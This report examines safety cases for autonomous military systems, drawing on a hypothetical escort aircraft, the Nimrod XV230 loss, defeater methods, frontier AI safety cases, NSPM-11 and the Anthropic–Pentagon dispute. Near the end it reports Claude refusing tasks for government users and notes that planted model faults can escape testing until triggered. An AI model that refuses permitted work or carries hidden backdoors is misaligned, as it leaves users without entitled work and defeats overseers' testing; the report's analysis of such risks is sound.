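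The researchers also interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry. Most of them confused automated systems, which follow fixed rules, with autonomous ones. They agreed that operators should be able to turn autonomy up or down. Spayne and colleagues infer that autonomy is a state a system enters rather than a fixed property, and that designers should use it sparingly. They call widespread procurement of systems that are normally autonomous "unviable at this time".

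Twenty interviews are a small basis for such a broad conclusion, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary. The advice to ask whether each function needs autonomy is still sound. The example aircraft's flight controller needs autonomy because a remote pilot on a slow link cannot make rapid corrections. The case for letting the aircraft choose its own targets would have to be much stronger, since people can make that choice whenever the link works and there is time.

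### When safety, law and effectiveness disagree

Suppose the example aircraft finds a launcher beside a clinic, and the launcher is about to fire at the fighter. The most effective action is to attack at once. Holding fire would protect the patients but expose the fighter's crew. The Ministry of Defence's definition of safety covers harm to both its own employees and the public, so the risk to life counts as a safety risk either way. The law of armed conflict applies a different test, which forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander could therefore lawfully order an attack that kills people the safety case was meant to protect.

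An attack can also be unlawful without causing any of the hazards listed in the safety case. If the launcher's crew has surrendered, shooting at the launcher is a war crime, but a safety case that covers only aircraft losses and civilian deaths would not reveal the problem.

Some design choices involve all three. For example, the aircraft might be allowed to request an attack only when the recogniser's confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold might cut mislabelled ambulances from ten in 1,000 to two, but also cut the share of launchers that the aircraft reports from 90 per cent to 60, so more launchers would survive to fire at the fighter. Testers can measure this trade-off, but the evidence does not determine which setting is right.

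British air-safety rules offer limited help here. The Military Aviation Authority's manual treats a weapon's lethality as outside air safety, though it recommends approaching safety and capability together. Its notice on AI covers systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, but does not mention targeting, so a programme could follow it in full and still have no official method for the protected-object branch.

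The case would be clearer if it argued for safety, lawfulness and effectiveness under separate top claims that draw on the same evidence. The recogniser's test results would appear under all three, so the effect of changing its threshold would show up in each. The duty holder, a legal adviser and the operational commander could then each see whether a change that strengthens one claim weakens another. With a single claim that the aircraft is "acceptable", a gain in effectiveness could hide a loss in safety.

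### After a software update

A safety case describes one version of a system. When engineers change the system, they have to work out which evidence still applies, and the links between claims and evidence make this much easier.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained flight controller | The proof and tests of the floor mechanism | Handling tests, and how often the backup takes over |
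| Retrained recogniser | The ground and border branches, limits on area and time | Recogniser tests, and exercises with commanders |
| New radio software | Recogniser tests on the range | Measured delays, and the deadline for an abort |
| Heavier missile | Recogniser tests on the range | The aircraft model, stopping distances and stall speed |

A new recogniser makes different mistakes, so the exercises with commanders need repeating, which is easy to forget because the commander has not changed. Suppose the old version made 100 errors, of which she caught 90. The new version makes only 50, but all the errors that disappeared were ones she would have caught. She still misses the same ten, now a fifth of the total instead of a tenth, so the number of wrong attacks is unchanged. If the owner updated the recogniser's error rate in the safety case but not the commander's miss rate, the case would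 wrongly show that the risk had halved.

The Military Aviation Authority requires the duty holder to review the whole case at least once every 12 months. A design change, an accident, a new operating context or a material change to the argument can require an earlier review. An annual review alone would be far too slow for a recogniser that engineers retrain every week. The owner could write the model's version number into the top claim, so that the case does not cover a new version until someone has repeated the tests. A supplier might also update a model without telling the owner, a problem that Lee and colleagues identify in AI applications built on other companies' models. The contract for the example aircraft should forbid this, and the aircraft should not arm if it is running a version that the duty holder has not approved.

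Between reviews, the owner can watch for counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its requirements. The Ministry of Defence's standard notes that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design, so analysts have to examine each surprise to check whether it is harmless. If commanders start rejecting twice as many of the aircraft's requests, the recogniser may have got worse, or the enemy may have begun to disguise ordinary lorries as launchers. If the enemy has changed tactics in this way, the operating conditions in the top claim no longer hold, and the safety case does not cover the next mission even though nobody has altered the software.

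## How is a safety case checked, and how do bad ones pass?

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received a fire warning eleven minutes later and turned towards Kandahar. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all fourteen people on board. The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before, had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

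### The Nimrod safety case

A duct carrying air at about 400 degrees ran through a compartment low in the Nimrod's fuselage where fuel could collect. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, seeped into the compartment and caught fire on the duct. If so, the danger came from a combination of parts, none of which had failed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the duct and the overflow valve were both working as designed. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling unit to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

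Regulations of September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000.

According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave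 (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The Authority's manual lists some of the errors they missed:

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft itself |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely in flight to run the extra cooling |
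| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

Any maintainer could have corrected the first and third statements by looking in the compartment, and any crew could have corrected the second. But according to Haddon-Cave, nobody at the fleet's home base took part in the work, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. The fourth statement fails a check that needs no access to the aircraft. If the figure was meant for a whole aircraft rather than each coupling, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night.

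According to Army Technology, the project team's leader later told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had left the fault undetected. Haddon-Cave went further and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is hard to be sure of, because somebody would still have had to pay for a repair, but it is plausible, because the engineers had already given the hazard a number and only had to finish analysing it.

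### Why nobody caught the errors

Everyone involved believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. For someone with no other information, the formula from the discussion of testing gives a system with 30 clean years a 75 per cent chance of another ten. Even that is too high for the Nimrod, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old and the fleet had been flying much harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a section of the same ducting burst on another Nimrod. Anyone trying to find out whether the aircraft was safe would have treated the burst as important evidence, but the people preparing the safety case thought they already knew, so they treated it as a repair job.

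Paperwork then took the place of analysis. Haddon-Cave complains of consultants who wrote long reports about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices. Other industries have had the same trouble. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns its inspectors about authors who make an unsupported assumption early in a safety case and later treat it as fact, and about expert judgement that nearly always favours the claim. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard from a former railway inspector that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

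The reviewers also depended on the safety case's author. Three organisations approved the Nimrod case. If each had an even chance of noticing that H73 was unfinished, and each checked independently, the chance that at least one would notice was 88 per cent. If two of them relied on what the third told them, it was 50 per cent. QinetiQ was a separate company, but this was little use because it didn't read the reports. By contrast, the Nimrod Review worked in ministry premises with some staff seconded from the ministry, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that its conclusions and its naming of the people at fault left no doubt about its independence.

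Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but have the armed forces write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would argue that they had controlled the risks, not that the aircraft was safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. His review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010.

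### Looking for defeaters

A reviewer needs a way to look for flaws in a safety case's argument. At each step, the reviewer can ask whether the sub-claims, if all true, would guarantee the claim, whether the evidence favours the sub-claim it is cited for, and what could still make the claim false.

An answer that casts doubt on the argument is called a defeater. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend their own method, Assurance 2.0, which requires a strong case to be "indefeasible", meaning that people have searched hard for defeaters, dealt with those they found, and do not expect new information to overturn the conclusion. Each step should also be deductive, so if the sub-claims do not guarantee the claim, the author has to add what is missing as another sub-claim for reviewers to examine.

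Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from a similar idea. Confidence in a claim should grow as engineers eliminate reasons to doubt it, however much supporting evidence they already have. These reasons are called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the sub-claims establish the claim.

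All of these could occur in the protected-object branch of the example aircraft's case. Its claim is that the aircraft attacks a protected object in at most one mission in 10,000. The three sub-claims are that a protected object is present in 10% of missions, that the recogniser mislabels it as a launcher in 1% of those missions, and that the commander misses 10% of those errors.

An undercutting defeater is that all three can go wrong together. Fighting produces both smoke and casualties, so ambulances are most likely to be around when they are hardest to recognise. (The operating conditions require 20 kilometres of visibility, but one burning lorry can hide a street in an otherwise clear valley.) The figures might be:

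| | Smoke near the target | Clear air |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missions | 20% | 80% |
| Protected object present | 30% | 5% |
| Recogniser mislabels it | 3% | 0.5% |
| Commander misses the error | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong attacks per 10,000 such missions | 27 | 0.1 |

Measurements spread evenly over all missions would give averages of 10, 1 and 10 per cent, matching the author's figures, but the aircraft would make about 5.5 wrong attacks in 10,000 missions instead of one. The owner can remove nearly all of the excess by forbidding attacks when there is smoke near the target, but then the aircraft can't use its weapons in a fifth of missions. The argument also needs a new sub-claim that a person or system reliably detects the smoke, and the reviewer then looks for defeaters to that sub-claim.

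An undermining defeater concerns the commander. Suppose the evidence for her figure is an exercise in which she caught nine of ten errors that testers had inserted, and the reviewer discovers that all ten pictures were clear. Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its alternatives. One measure of this, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

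$$F = \frac{P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \text{not } C)}{P(E \mid C) + P(E \mid \text{not } C)},$$

where $E$ is the evidence and $C$ the claim. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value of zero means that the evidence is irrelevant.

Here $C$ is the claim that she misses a tenth of the recogniser's errors. The alternative is that she misses eight tenths, because most of those errors come from haze or netting that also hides the ambulance from her. If the exercise had used a realistic mix of pictures, the probability of her catching nine errors out of ten would have been 39 per cent under the claim and less than one in 100,000 under the alternative, so $F$ would have been almost 1. But the exercise used clear pictures, in which she catches nine in ten errors under either hypothesis. Both probabilities are therefore 39 per cent, $F$ is zero, and the result gives no reason to believe the claim.

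To resolve this defeater, testers have to repeat the exercise with errors the recogniser really makes. They may find that she misses eight in ten of these errors, or three in ten if she also has a radar image. Either result means the defeater has succeeded, and the owner must change the case. If she misses three in ten, the expected number of wrong attacks rises to 3 in 10,000 missions. Excluding main roads, as in the earlier calculation, lowers it to 0.6 in 10,000.

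One example of a rebutting defeater is an ambulance that drives up after the commander has approved the attack. Under the earlier time budget, she cannot respond to anything in the last 11 seconds before impact. If an ambulance reaches the target area once an hour on average, each attack has about a 0.3 per cent chance of one arriving in those seconds. With one attack in every ten missions, that adds 3 wrong attacks in 10,000 missions, although none of the three sub-claims is false. An ambulance at 60 kilometres an hour covers 183 metres in 11 seconds. If the missile is dangerous out to 100 metres, a rule against attacking anything within 300 metres of a road would remove most of this risk. An ambulance could still cross a field, and the owner has to record this residual risk and decide whether to accept it.

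Some defeaters fail because the designers can answer them. For example, a reviewer might object that jamming could leave the commander approving an attack from an old picture. The designers can answer that the aircraft holds fire when the link is down. The reviewer should then point out that a working link can still deliver a frozen picture. A time stamp on the picture, checked by the release circuit, would resolve that objection.

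Nobody can prove that a search for defeaters is complete, so calling an argument "indefeasible" is always a judgement. An incomplete search can still be useful. "Unless the duct is hot in flight" would have been an obvious defeater for the Nimrod's fire argument, and any crew member could have confirmed that the duct was hot.

### Can confidence be given a number?

The authority approving the aircraft may want to know how confident to be in the whole argument. Goodenough and colleagues suggest counting how many of the identified defeaters reviewers have eliminated. If they have eliminated eight out of ten, confidence is "eight out of ten", which is a tally and not a probability. It shows which defeaters remain, but a reviewer can raise the score by adding trivial ones and dismissing them.

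Other researchers assign a probability to each sub-claim and use these to calculate the probability of the top claim, which falls quickly as sub-claims are added. If a case needs 50 sub-claims and the authority is 99 per cent sure of each, it can be only 61 per cent sure that all are true when the doubts are independent, and perhaps as little as 50 per cent otherwise. Methods that avoid this fall can hide a fatal gap. For example, an analyst might average ten sub-claims about the altitude floor, with nine at 99 per cent and one, that the altimeter works, at zero. The average is 89 per cent, even though the argument fails without a working altimeter.

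In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published techniques for quantifying confidence in a safety case. They got implausible results from every technique by altering the examples its inventors had used. They also found that the inventors had usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a historical study. They concluded that nobody should rely on such numbers to approve a critical system until someone has validated them, and that still seems right. A score of 97 per cent is useful only if cases with that score turn out to be right more often than cases that score 80 per cent.

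Bloomfield and Rushby use a number in a narrower way, to combine an assurance case with testing. Suppose the case makes an authority 95 per cent sure that a system contains no dangerous fault, and the system then runs for $n$ hours without failing. Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would have got through those hours. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, the chance that this one gets through another $10n$ hours is

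$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\,x^{11}}{0.95 + 0.05\,x},$$

which is at least 96 per cent whatever the value of $x$. Someone with no prior opinion would put the chance at one in eleven, or 9 per cent. This is how airliners can meet targets that testing alone could never confirm. A manufacturer tests for 10,000 hours to support the first 100,000 hours of service, and then uses that service to support the next period.

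The result depends heavily on the authority's initial 95 per cent confidence. If the authority should have been only 50 per cent sure, the guaranteed figure drops from 96 per cent to 60 per cent. The people who signed the Nimrod case would presumably have reported high confidence too. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that the method may not apply to learned components, because the initial confidence must come from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Engineers could claim that understanding of the monitor that protects the example aircraft's altitude floor, but not of its target recogniser.

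### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Safety cases are widely used, but it is much less clear whether they reduce accidents. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation.

Robust evidence that safety cases reduce accidents would be hard to get. If they halved the accident rate, researchers would need data from enough flying to produce about 45 accidents without safety cases and 23 with them to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Military fleets rarely lose that many aircraft while everything else stays the same. Britain introduced a new regulator and personally accountable duty holders at the same time as it reformed its safety cases, so a fall in accidents would not show which change had worked.

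Individual incidents are ambiguous. Aerossurance reports that the Royal Air Force effectively grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft in 2016, after a routine inspection found serious wiring problems. The grounding may show that commanders had become more willing to stop flying, but it may also show that a safety case had missed the ageing of the wiring, a weakness Haddon-Cave had described seven years earlier.

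Nancy Leveson, who developed the STAMP accident model, made the best-known argument against safety cases in 2011. She argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias: they will look for evidence that it is safe and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. The Nimrod safety case fits her argument closely, since the people who wrote it began by believing the aircraft was safe and found what they expected.

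Defenders of safety cases have several replies. Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 build the search for contrary evidence into the case itself. An author can use Leveson's own hazard analysis, STPA, to find the hazards, as York's SACE method suggests. Somebody always has to decide whether a system is safe enough, so abandoning the written argument would leave the same reasoning in people's heads, where nobody else can challenge it. Haddon-Cave, who had studied the worst example in detail, still calls safety cases "invaluable".

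These replies show that a safety case can resist confirmation bias, but not that it usually does. An engineer whose company urgently needs approval can write weak defeaters as easily as weak arguments. A sensible authority would therefore have people who gain nothing from approval search for defeaters, and let them inspect the aircraft and talk to its crews. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at York whom Haddon-Cave quotes, observed that the skills needed to challenge a case are too often missing.

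### Recording defeaters, and finding them with language models

A well-founded doubt about a safety case is of little use if the next reviewer never hears of it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) studied 46 papers on safety cases and related fields and found that engineers document such doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently. Some published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". They drew 16 criteria for a good record from the papers, including who raised the doubt, what triggered it, which version of the system it concerns, why it was dismissed and what risk remains. They propose a form, the Defeater Card, that groups these criteria under what, why, who, when, where and how.

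One of their cards concerns a small drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument assumes that combining radar, camera and radio signals makes detection more reliable. But when the sensors disagree, the software can alternate between "avoid" and "ignore", as it did in 15 of 100 test missions. Combining badly calibrated sensors can even amplify their errors. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

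The card makes a hidden assumption visible, but completing it does not guarantee a full remedy. It lists radar clutter as one cause, for example, and moving the camera does nothing about that. The researchers leave the defeater open and acknowledge a remaining risk of missed aircraft. They have not yet tested whether engineers who use the cards find more faults or make better decisions. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a safety case's writers record many harmless doubts and leave out the serious ones.

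Several research groups now use large language models to suggest defeaters. Gohar and colleagues cite this work but give no accuracy figures, which would need careful interpretation. Suppose experts have listed 20 defeaters for a case, and a model proposes 80, of which 24 are valid. If 16 of the 24 are on the experts' list, the model has found 80 per cent of the known defeaters, and 30 per cent of its suggestions are valid. The eight valid new defeaters may well justify the time spent rejecting 56 invalid suggestions. But if the experts' list was published before the model was trained, the model may have reproduced some of the 16 from its training data.

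The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters both have missed. If the experts and the model search independently, the estimated total is

$$\frac{20 \times 24}{16} = 30.$$

Together they have found 28, which leaves an estimated two. The estimate is too low if the same defeaters are hard for both to find. A model that read only the Nimrod's safety case could not have known that the compartment lacked a fire suppression system, because the document described one. Language models are likely to be most useful for finding gaps in reasoning and contradictions between documents, and people still have to check the documents against the equipment itself.

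### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have also adopted the idea of a safety case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, argue that this work uses the term but omits much of the method.

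They object mainly to its focus on the moment of release. A developer tests a finished model, fails to find a dangerous ability, and argues that the model is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers do test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but the engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record how they reduced each risk, from before training until the model's retirement.

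Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. One influential paper considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear when a smaller fault, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard. Another example offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyber-attack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues fear a return to "paper safety", the problem with the Nimrod's safety case.

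Much of this criticism is fair, but the researchers making it are recommending their own field's methods, which nobody has shown to reduce accidents. They accept that many quantitative techniques may not work for general-purpose models and that the developers' tests have significant rigour. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases themselves, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

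The criticism matters to a defence ministry that wants to use such a model. Suppose the example aircraft's commander gives spoken orders, and a language model turns them into tasks. She tells the aircraft to keep away from the clinic by the bridge, and the model marks the wrong clinic. This error might kill a dozen people, but a developer's case that covers only catastrophes would not address it. The ministry therefore can't use that case in its own as evidence that the model is safe for the escort. It has to do its own hazard analysis, and to complete the argument it would need information about training and later changes that developers may not share.

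Without that information, the ministry can follow what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, which means assuming as little as possible about the AI and guarding it with simpler systems. Conventional software could draw the model's interpretation on a map and wait for the commander to confirm it, and the release circuit could block firing outside the confirmed area. The safety argument would depend on the map, the circuit and the commander, so the developer could replace the model without invalidating the argument.

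This works because a boundary on a map is easy to check. If the same model summarises intelligence reports and leaves out the one that mentions the clinic, the commander will see a clear map and confirm it. No simple mechanism can detect the omission, because that requires understanding the reports. For that use, the ministry would need evidence about the model's own reliability, or a person who reads the original reports before anyone approves an attack.

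## What must a state possess to assure a system for itself?

A ministry can buy an excellent safety case and still depend on the supplier for every fact in it. Engineers and lawyers have no established term for a state's ability to check such a case for itself. "National assurability" is a working name for it: a state's ability to establish by its own means, and keep establishing, that a system is safe, controllable and lawful for a stated use. A state needs six things for this:

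- access to the evidence, meaning the design, the training data, the model and the test records
- people who can understand that evidence
- testers who do not answer to the supplier or the programme
- authority to refuse the system
- control over changes to the system and over its availability
- monitoring once the system is in service

### What fails when one is missing

Suppose a foreign company offers the example aircraft with a summary stating that its target recogniser is 99 per cent accurate. As Shaya's radar experiments showed, a network can score this well partly by recognising the background. To check for this, an official needs the model, not just the summary. She would also need the training data to learn that it included no pictures of ambulances under netting. A state should secure rights to both the model and the data in the original contract, because a supplier has little reason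 to hand over its data later. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* likewise advises lawyers to discuss rights in military AI before their clients seek a defence contract.

Evidence is of little use to people who can't interpret it. The Nimrod project team approved the manufacturer's reports without reading them carefully. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some US officials describe difficulty getting data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals. An agency in that position could receive all of a system's training data and learn almost nothing from it.

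Independent testers matter partly because somebody has to decide which trials count. Suppose the recogniser makes ten errors in 1,000 trials. The supplier's engineers discard 50 trials because of a camera fault, and six of the ten errors are among them. They then report four errors in 950, or 0.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent, even though cameras will also develop faults in war. The engineers may be sincere, since people look harder for a camera fault after a bad result than after a good one.

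Even good testers can only write warnings if they have no authority to refuse a system. Hawley warned in 1992 about how the Army planned to use Patriot's automatic mode, and could do nothing more. A state must also be able to manage without the system it refuses. If it has one supplier, no crewed aircraft left and a war starting next month, it will probably accept whatever the supplier delivers.

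If a state does not control changes to the system, the supplier may replace the recogniser overnight, leaving the state with test results for a model that is no longer on board. Availability is a separate problem. If the aircraft needs a daily code from the supplier's server before it will start, the supplier or its government can ground the fleet.

To monitor the system, the ministry needs the original pictures and logs. If the aircraft sends these only to the company, the ministry will not learn of a rise in errors until the company chooses to report it.

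### What NSPM-11 orders

The US government set out its version of these requirements in June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum orders defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that any AI they adopt has four properties.

| Property | Definition in the memorandum, in brief | A question it raises about the example aircraft |
|---|---|---|
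| Reliability | Performs as required under given conditions | How often does the recogniser err in clear daylight? |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | How often does it err in smoke, or against a new disguise? |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Can engineers train it to be more cautious near roads? |
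| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed | Can the commander see a mistake in time to abort? |

"Controllability" has a wider meaning here than in control theory, because it includes being able to observe the system. This is an improvement, because the Patriot crews could hold fire but had no way to see that they should. But the definition gives no time limit, so an abort order that reaches the missile three seconds late could still count as corrective action. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) describes a related principle in existing frameworks, governability, which requires that people can disengage or deactivate a model that behaves in unintended ways.

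The four properties do not include safety. The Harpy-type drone that strikes a radar beside a hospital could score well on all four. The same clause also requires systems to operate in accordance with the law, which would cover some of these cases.

The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this through "contractual clauses or other means". In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's requirements to become contract terms. A contract gives the government a remedy after a company breaks it, but it does not prevent the company from acting, and it does not bind adversaries. To prevent a company from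 acting, an agency would have to run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and control access to it. Nobody can fully meet the requirement on adversaries, because an enemy can degrade a system by jamming its radio link.

Three of its orders would add to the government's ability to judge AI systems for itself:

| Order | Due in 2026 | What officials owe by that date |
|---|---|---|
| AI test range for national security | 3 September | A plan for computing facilities that should include setting up the range |
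| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October | A joint strategy with baseline security practices |
| Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation | 3 October | Methods submitted to two White House officials for review |

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials met these deadlines, because the test methods can be classified and the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate". Even if the plan for the test range is finished on time, the range itself must still be built, which also requires money from Congress. Until testers have used the methods and worked on the range, both are best treated as orders rather than capabilities. Adoption has moved faster. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the Pentagon had already announced agreements in May to put eight companies' AI on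 its classified networks.

(The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.)

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clause about companies disabling systems followed a public quarrel between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. The terms for defence work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the negotiations in detail.

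Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail, not on doubts about the military's expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. That would be a serious handicap in a fight. The America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A Pentagon spokesman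 said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide how Claude is used than about the uses themselves.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

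On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law in question concerned sabotage by an adversary. In a four-page memorandum justifying its designation, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied on its loss of trust in the company. The judge found this loss of trust hard to reconcile with the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about using its newer model, Mythos.

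On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Anthropic had also built restrictions into the model, and the majority thought it reasonable to fear that the company might do so again. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

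Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The refusals that the California court examined occurred when a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, so the appeals court relied on the company's role in training the model and on possible updates. The California court had found that each update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests before approving.

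The Pentagon can fairly reply that tests do not find everything. The National Academies committee found that testers may miss a fault planted in a model until something triggers it. A buyer that cannot rule out hidden behaviour has to rely partly on the developer's good faith, and it has reason to leave a developer it no longer trusts. But that reason applies to every supplier, and the Pentagon would need to rely less on good faith if it had better access to evidence and stronger testers of its own.

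Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, though the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

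### Available is not the same as safe

At a hearing in May, one judge worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and another called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Remarks like these combine the worry that the model might refuse to work when soldiers need it with the worry that it might do the wrong thing.

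Availability and behaviour need separate checks. Officials check availability by asking where the software runs, who holds the keys and whether a second supplier exists. They check behaviour with tests and a safety case. An aircraft with an excellent recogniser may still be one that its supplier can ground from abroad, and an aircraft that runs entirely on the ministry's computers, with all the keys held by the ministry, may still attack ambulances.

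Suppose a model receives 10,000 lawful requests, refuses 50 and gets ten wrong. A supplier's promise that the model will never refuse would remove the 50 refusals but not the ten errors. If the refused requests were unusual and the model would have got a fifth of them wrong, errors would double to 20. But refusals can also do harm, because the fighter's crew may die if the aircraft won't attack a launcher that is about to fire at the fighter.

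Replacing a supplier to make a system more available can also weaken the evidence about how the system behaves. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If testers ran ten independent trials a day throughout that period and saw no errors in all 1,800, they could conclude only that the replacement's error rate is below about 1 in 600. That may be good enough for software that drafts reports, but not for a weapon.

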